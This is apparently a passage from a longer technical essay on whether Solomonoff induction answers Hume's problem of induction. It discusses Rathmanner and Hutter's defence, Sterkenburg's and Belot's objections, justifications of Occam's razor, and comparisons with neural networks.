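In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies the conclusions people draw from experience. We expect the next flame to be hot because every earlier flame was hot, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. The only evidence for this assumption is that it has held so far, so the justification is circular. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus had already argued that someone who generalises from some cases may have missed an exception, and that nobody can check infinitely many cases.

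A learner that predicts with M never knows how many more mistakes it will make, but on a computable sequence the number is finite. Some theorists think this comes close to answering Hume's problem of induction.

### The case that the bound answers Hume

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in the same sense that classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. The guarantee assumes only that some program produces the data. The learner doesn't need to know what pattern the data follow, or even what kind of pattern to look for. Not knowing which program produces the data adds at most k mistakes plus a constant.

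Hume thought that induction relies on the uniformity of nature. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the bound on future errors does not assume uniformity. A computable sequence may follow one rule for 999,999 rounds and a different rule from round 1,000,000 on. Encoding that round number with the digit-doubling code takes 42 bits, so the change raises the mistake bound by 42 plus the length of the new rule and a constant. The bound on future errors includes the term K(μ|x), which is small if the past is a good guide to the source and large if it is not. But the learner cannot compute this term, so it doesn't know whether the past is a good guide.

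M also handles general laws better than some older methods. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. After n black ravens and no others, the probability that the next m ravens are all black is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million black ravens, the next one is almost certain to be black, but there is only about a one-half chance that the next million will all be black. The probability that every future raven is black is 0, however many black ravens have appeared. Under M, the probability of the general law tends to 1, as in the sunrise example.

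Hutter conceded in 2009 that such arguments, despite their force, were probably not yet enough to convince the scientific world.

### Computability as an assumption

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every mechanical procedure. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that essentially every conceivable natural environment is a computable source. They add that the laws of physics are precise and that every physical system we know of is computable.

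The original Church-Turing thesis is about procedures, and the claim that nature is computable goes further. Sterkenburg, citing the philosopher Colin Howson, regards this claim as an inductive assumption. It is very general but still rules out some possibilities. The statistician Schervish joked in 1985 that computability restricts statisticians but apparently not nature. The main evidence for the claim is that computable theories have worked so far, which raises Hume's question of whether past success is a reason to expect future success.

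For a Bayesian mixture, the guarantee assumes that the true source has positive weight. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that adding all the incomputable sources to the mixture would change nothing, because their weight is zero. No amount of data can raise a weight of zero. Any choice of weights must leave some sources at zero, since only countably many can have positive weight.

No finite data can refute the assumption that the source is computable, because every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence. For the same reason, the assumption alone guarantees little about finite data. The shortest program for the target may have to contain the first million bits, so the bound allows a mistake in each of the first million rounds. To expect few mistakes in a human lifetime, one has to assume that the source is simple as well as computable. Few strings are simple in this sense, since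 fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits has a self-delimiting program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

Defenders can also weaken the assumption. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is an incomputable number close to 70%. No computable measure matches this source exactly, but Laplace's rule is computable and learns the chance from the tosses. On 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, its total logarithmic loss is about 6 bits more than the best fixed probability's, and this difference grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. M's loss is at most the loss of Laplace's rule plus a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter generalise this to any incomputable source: if some computable predictor's probabilities come close to the true ones, as measured by relative entropy, then so do M's.

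### How common failure is

For any predictor that makes definite guesses, each pattern of right and wrong guesses comes from exactly one binary string of data. Over ten rounds, every such predictor therefore makes no mistakes on one of the 1,024 possible strings, five mistakes on 252 and ten mistakes on one, with an average of five. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result, showing that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets.

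Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind such averages absurd. If every raven so far has been black, nobody thinks the next one is equally likely to be black or white. They think the world is clearly full of structure and that a learner should exploit it.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results that do not depend on averages. If a predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on a sequence, its own guesses after the last mistake give the rest of the sequence. For a given predictor, the data up to that point therefore determine the whole sequence, and there are only countably many finite strings. So every predictor, computable or not, makes infinitely many mistakes on all but countably many sequences.

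There is also no best predictor. Given any predictor and any countable set of further sequences, Belot constructs a new predictor that eventually makes no mistakes on the sequences the old one could handle or on the added ones. The new predictor switches between the old one and a search through the added sequences each time it makes a mistake. If either method can handle the target, the switching eventually stops. Every predictor also has an "evil twin" that always guesses the opposite, so the two never succeed on the same sequence. M's twin makes no mistakes on z, the sequence on which M is always wrong.

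A weaker standard requires only that the proportion of mistakes tend to zero. Always guessing 1 meets it on uncountably many sequences, since the bits in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can be anything if all the others are 1. Counting sequences no longer separates success from failure, so Belot uses a game to compare the sequences on which a predictor succeeds with those on which it fails. Two players build a sequence by taking turns adding a finite string of any length, the first trying to make the predictor succeed and the second trying to make it fail.

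The second player can always win by doubling the length of the sequence at each turn with bits that contradict the predictor's guesses. At the end of each of these turns, at least half of all the guesses have been wrong, even if the predictor got every one of the first player's bits right. The proportion of mistakes therefore can't tend to zero. Mathematicians call a set meagre if the second player can always keep the sequence out of it, and they treat such sets as negligibly small.

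If the predictor is computable, the second player's strategy is computable too. Belot therefore concludes that a computable predictor's successes are rare even among the computable sequences, although it succeeds on countably infinitely many of them and fails on countably infinitely many. A self-describing sequence begins with the number of a program that generates it. For every computable predictor, there is a self-describing sequence on which its proportion of mistakes does not go to zero. This last result does not apply to M because M is incomputable.

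The cardinality results and the game give no information about which sequence nature will produce, so a defender of M can accept all of Belot's theorems and still expect a computable sequence. But Hume asked what justifies this kind of expectation, and the mistake bound assumes that the sequence is computable.

### Succeeding whenever a computable method can

A defender can also give up the claim about nature. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes two goals: a universally reliable method, which predicts well whatever process generates the data, and a universally optimal method, which does not do much worse than any other possible method, whatever the data.

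The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction by arguing that it is optimal. His "straight rule" takes the frequency observed so far as its estimate of the long-run frequency, so after 70 heads in 100 tosses it estimates 70%. If the frequency converges to a limit, the estimates converge to it too. If there is no limit, no method could have found one, so we lose nothing by using the rule. But other rules have the same guarantee. For example, one could estimate 99% for the first million tosses, whatever the results, and then follow the straight rule.

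Sterkenburg writes that Reichenbach's proposal was ultimately unconvincing, but considers a version for computable predictors more promising. The claim would be that M succeeds whenever some computable predictor does. Whether this is true depends on what counts as success.

If success means making finitely many mistakes, M succeeds on every sequence on which some computable predictor succeeds. The conversion from mistakes to mind changes produces a program that generates any such sequence, and M makes finitely many mistakes on any sequence a program generates.

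The claim also holds if success means that the proportion of mistakes tends to zero. To prove this, turn the computable predictor's guesses into probabilities by giving each guess 99%. A right guess then costs about 0.0145 bits of logarithmic loss and a wrong one about 6.64. M's total loss is at most a constant higher, and each of M's mistakes costs it at least one bit. If the other predictor makes e mistakes in n rounds, M therefore makes at most

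6.64e + 0.0145n + O(1)

mistakes. If e/n tends to zero, M's proportion of mistakes eventually stays below 1.5%. Using 99.9% or more in place of 99% lowers this limit as far as one likes.

The claim fails for predictors that are right only part of the time. On z, M is wrong in every round, but after any number of rounds, either "always 0" or "always 1" has been right at least half the time.

For mixtures in general, Sterkenburg rejects an even weaker claim about individual sequences as too strong. The claim is that if the probabilities of some predictor in the mixture converge to the correct bits, then so do the mixture's. A mixture of two predictors with equal starting weights gives a counterexample:

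- Predictor A gives the correct bit a probability of t/(t + 1) in round t, which tends to 1.
- Predictor B gives the correct bit a probability of 1, except in rounds 4, 16, 64 and all later powers of 4, where it gives 1/2.

Just before round 4¹⁰ (1,048,576), A has given the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and B has given them 2⁻⁹. B therefore has 2,048 times the weight of A, and the mixture gives the next correct bit a probability of about 1/2, although A gives it a probability close to 1. This recurs at every later power of 4, and B's advantage keeps growing. M avoids this problem because if a computable predictor's probabilities converge to the correct bits, the sequence is computable, so some program in M's mixture prints it exactly.

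M's regret bound for logarithmic loss holds on every sequence, and Sterkenburg adopts this form of optimality. But the argument counts only computable predictors as available methods, and M is not computable. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor has the same guarantee. A computable mixture is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the predictors it combines.

Even if M were available, this defence would show only that M learns the sequence if some computable method does. It would give no reason to expect tomorrow's prediction to be right.

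### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs an argument from the literature for Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses:

1. M prefers data with short programs.
2. M's predictions converge to the truth in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity converge to the truth in essentially every case.

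"Essentially every case" means every case in which a program can at least approximate the source from below. Sterkenburg combines this with a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2013. If one mixes all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, using any positive weights that a program can also approximate from below, the mixture is exactly the M of some universal machine. The weights can be chosen without regard to program length.

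The argument can therefore be restated without reference to simplicity. A predictor that assumes an approximable source converges to the truth if the source is approximable. Every Bayesian mixture likewise converges if the source is on its own list, so the argument gives no independent reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

The mistake bound leads to the same conclusion. Suppose two sequences have weights 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰, which give bounds of 10 and 40 mistakes. If we swap the weights, the bounds swap too, and both remain finite. We could do this for a billion pairs of sequences, always giving the more complicated one the larger weight, and the learner would still make finitely many mistakes on every target.

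We cannot favour complicated hypotheses without limit, though, because the weights in any mixture over an infinite list must tend to zero as descriptions get longer. This weak form of Occam's razor still allows any order of preference among the first billion hypotheses.

The advantage of length-based weights is that they do nearly as well as any other computable weights, for all targets at once. If another computable weighting gives a hypothesis weight w, that hypothesis can be given a self-delimiting code of about log₂(1/w) bits, which a program containing a description of the weighting can decode. If that description takes d bits, every hypothesis has a description length of at most about log₂(1/w) + d, so the length-based mistake bound exceeds the other weighting's bound by at most about d.

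The length-based bound is far better for some targets. The weights 0.7/(n(1 + log₂ n)²) from the section on voting allow about 1,020 mistakes on hypothesis number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but "2¹⁰⁰⁰" is a short description, so the length-based bound can be much smaller. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, says that the length-based weights give a better predictor than any others over a countable class. Rathmanner and Hutter say more cautiously that other reasonable weights give about the same bounds or weaker ones. In either case, the bound still depends on the universal machine, which determines d.

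Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the preference for short programs from equal treatment. If every 100-bit string has the same weight and the machine ignores any bits after the end of a program, a 10-bit program begins 2⁹⁰ of these strings and a 40-bit program only 2⁶⁰. The shorter program therefore has about a billion times the weight. Sterkenburg answers that the equal weights are not essential. One could choose the bits with a biased coin, so that a program's weight depended on how many zeros and ones it contained and not only on its length. Across all suitable universal machines, this gives the same class of predictors as equal weights do.

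Another defence of Occam's razor appeals to common sense. When a watch shows one o'clock, people believe the simpler explanation, that it is one o'clock, although it could be three o'clock and the watch two hours slow. Rathmanner and Hutter think people need this preference to live in a world with countless possible explanations. This is a good reason to think that people use Occam's razor, but it doesn't explain why the razor leads to true predictions.

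Because M gives simpler sequences more weight, after n black ravens its probability that the next one is not black is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)). An exception is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ravens than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this, arguing that simple numbers are more likely to be significant in a structured world. They add that the probability is tiny in both cases, and that uncertainty about the exact count would smooth out the difference.

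The link between simplicity and probability may be weaker in physical systems than on a universal machine. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies simple patterns that have low probability. For a finite-state transducer, a device with a fixed number of internal states that turns input strings into output strings, prediction accuracy under uniform sampling was only 63%. The paper concludes that Solomonoff induction remains valid in such settings but is less likely to predict correctly, which somewhat weakens the case for Occam's razor in the physical world.

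### The comparison with neural networks

Some researchers use Solomonoff induction to help explain why neural networks often predict well on data they have not seen. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues on networks that learn Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. Mingard and colleagues found that if one sets a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function roughly follows 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is an estimate of the function's complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression. A function with an estimate 10 bits lower is therefore about 1,000 times as likely. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, which also includes all hypotheses and gives exponentially more weight to simple ones.

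Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating this preference as a stand-in for a universal one. Lempel–Ziv compression detects some patterns and misses others, as any computable method must. A neural network is also a computable learner, so M's guarantee for all computable sequences does not carry over to it. Sterkenburg thinks that identifying the functions a network favours is only the start of an explanation, and that researchers still have to work out which kinds of data that preference is appropriate for.
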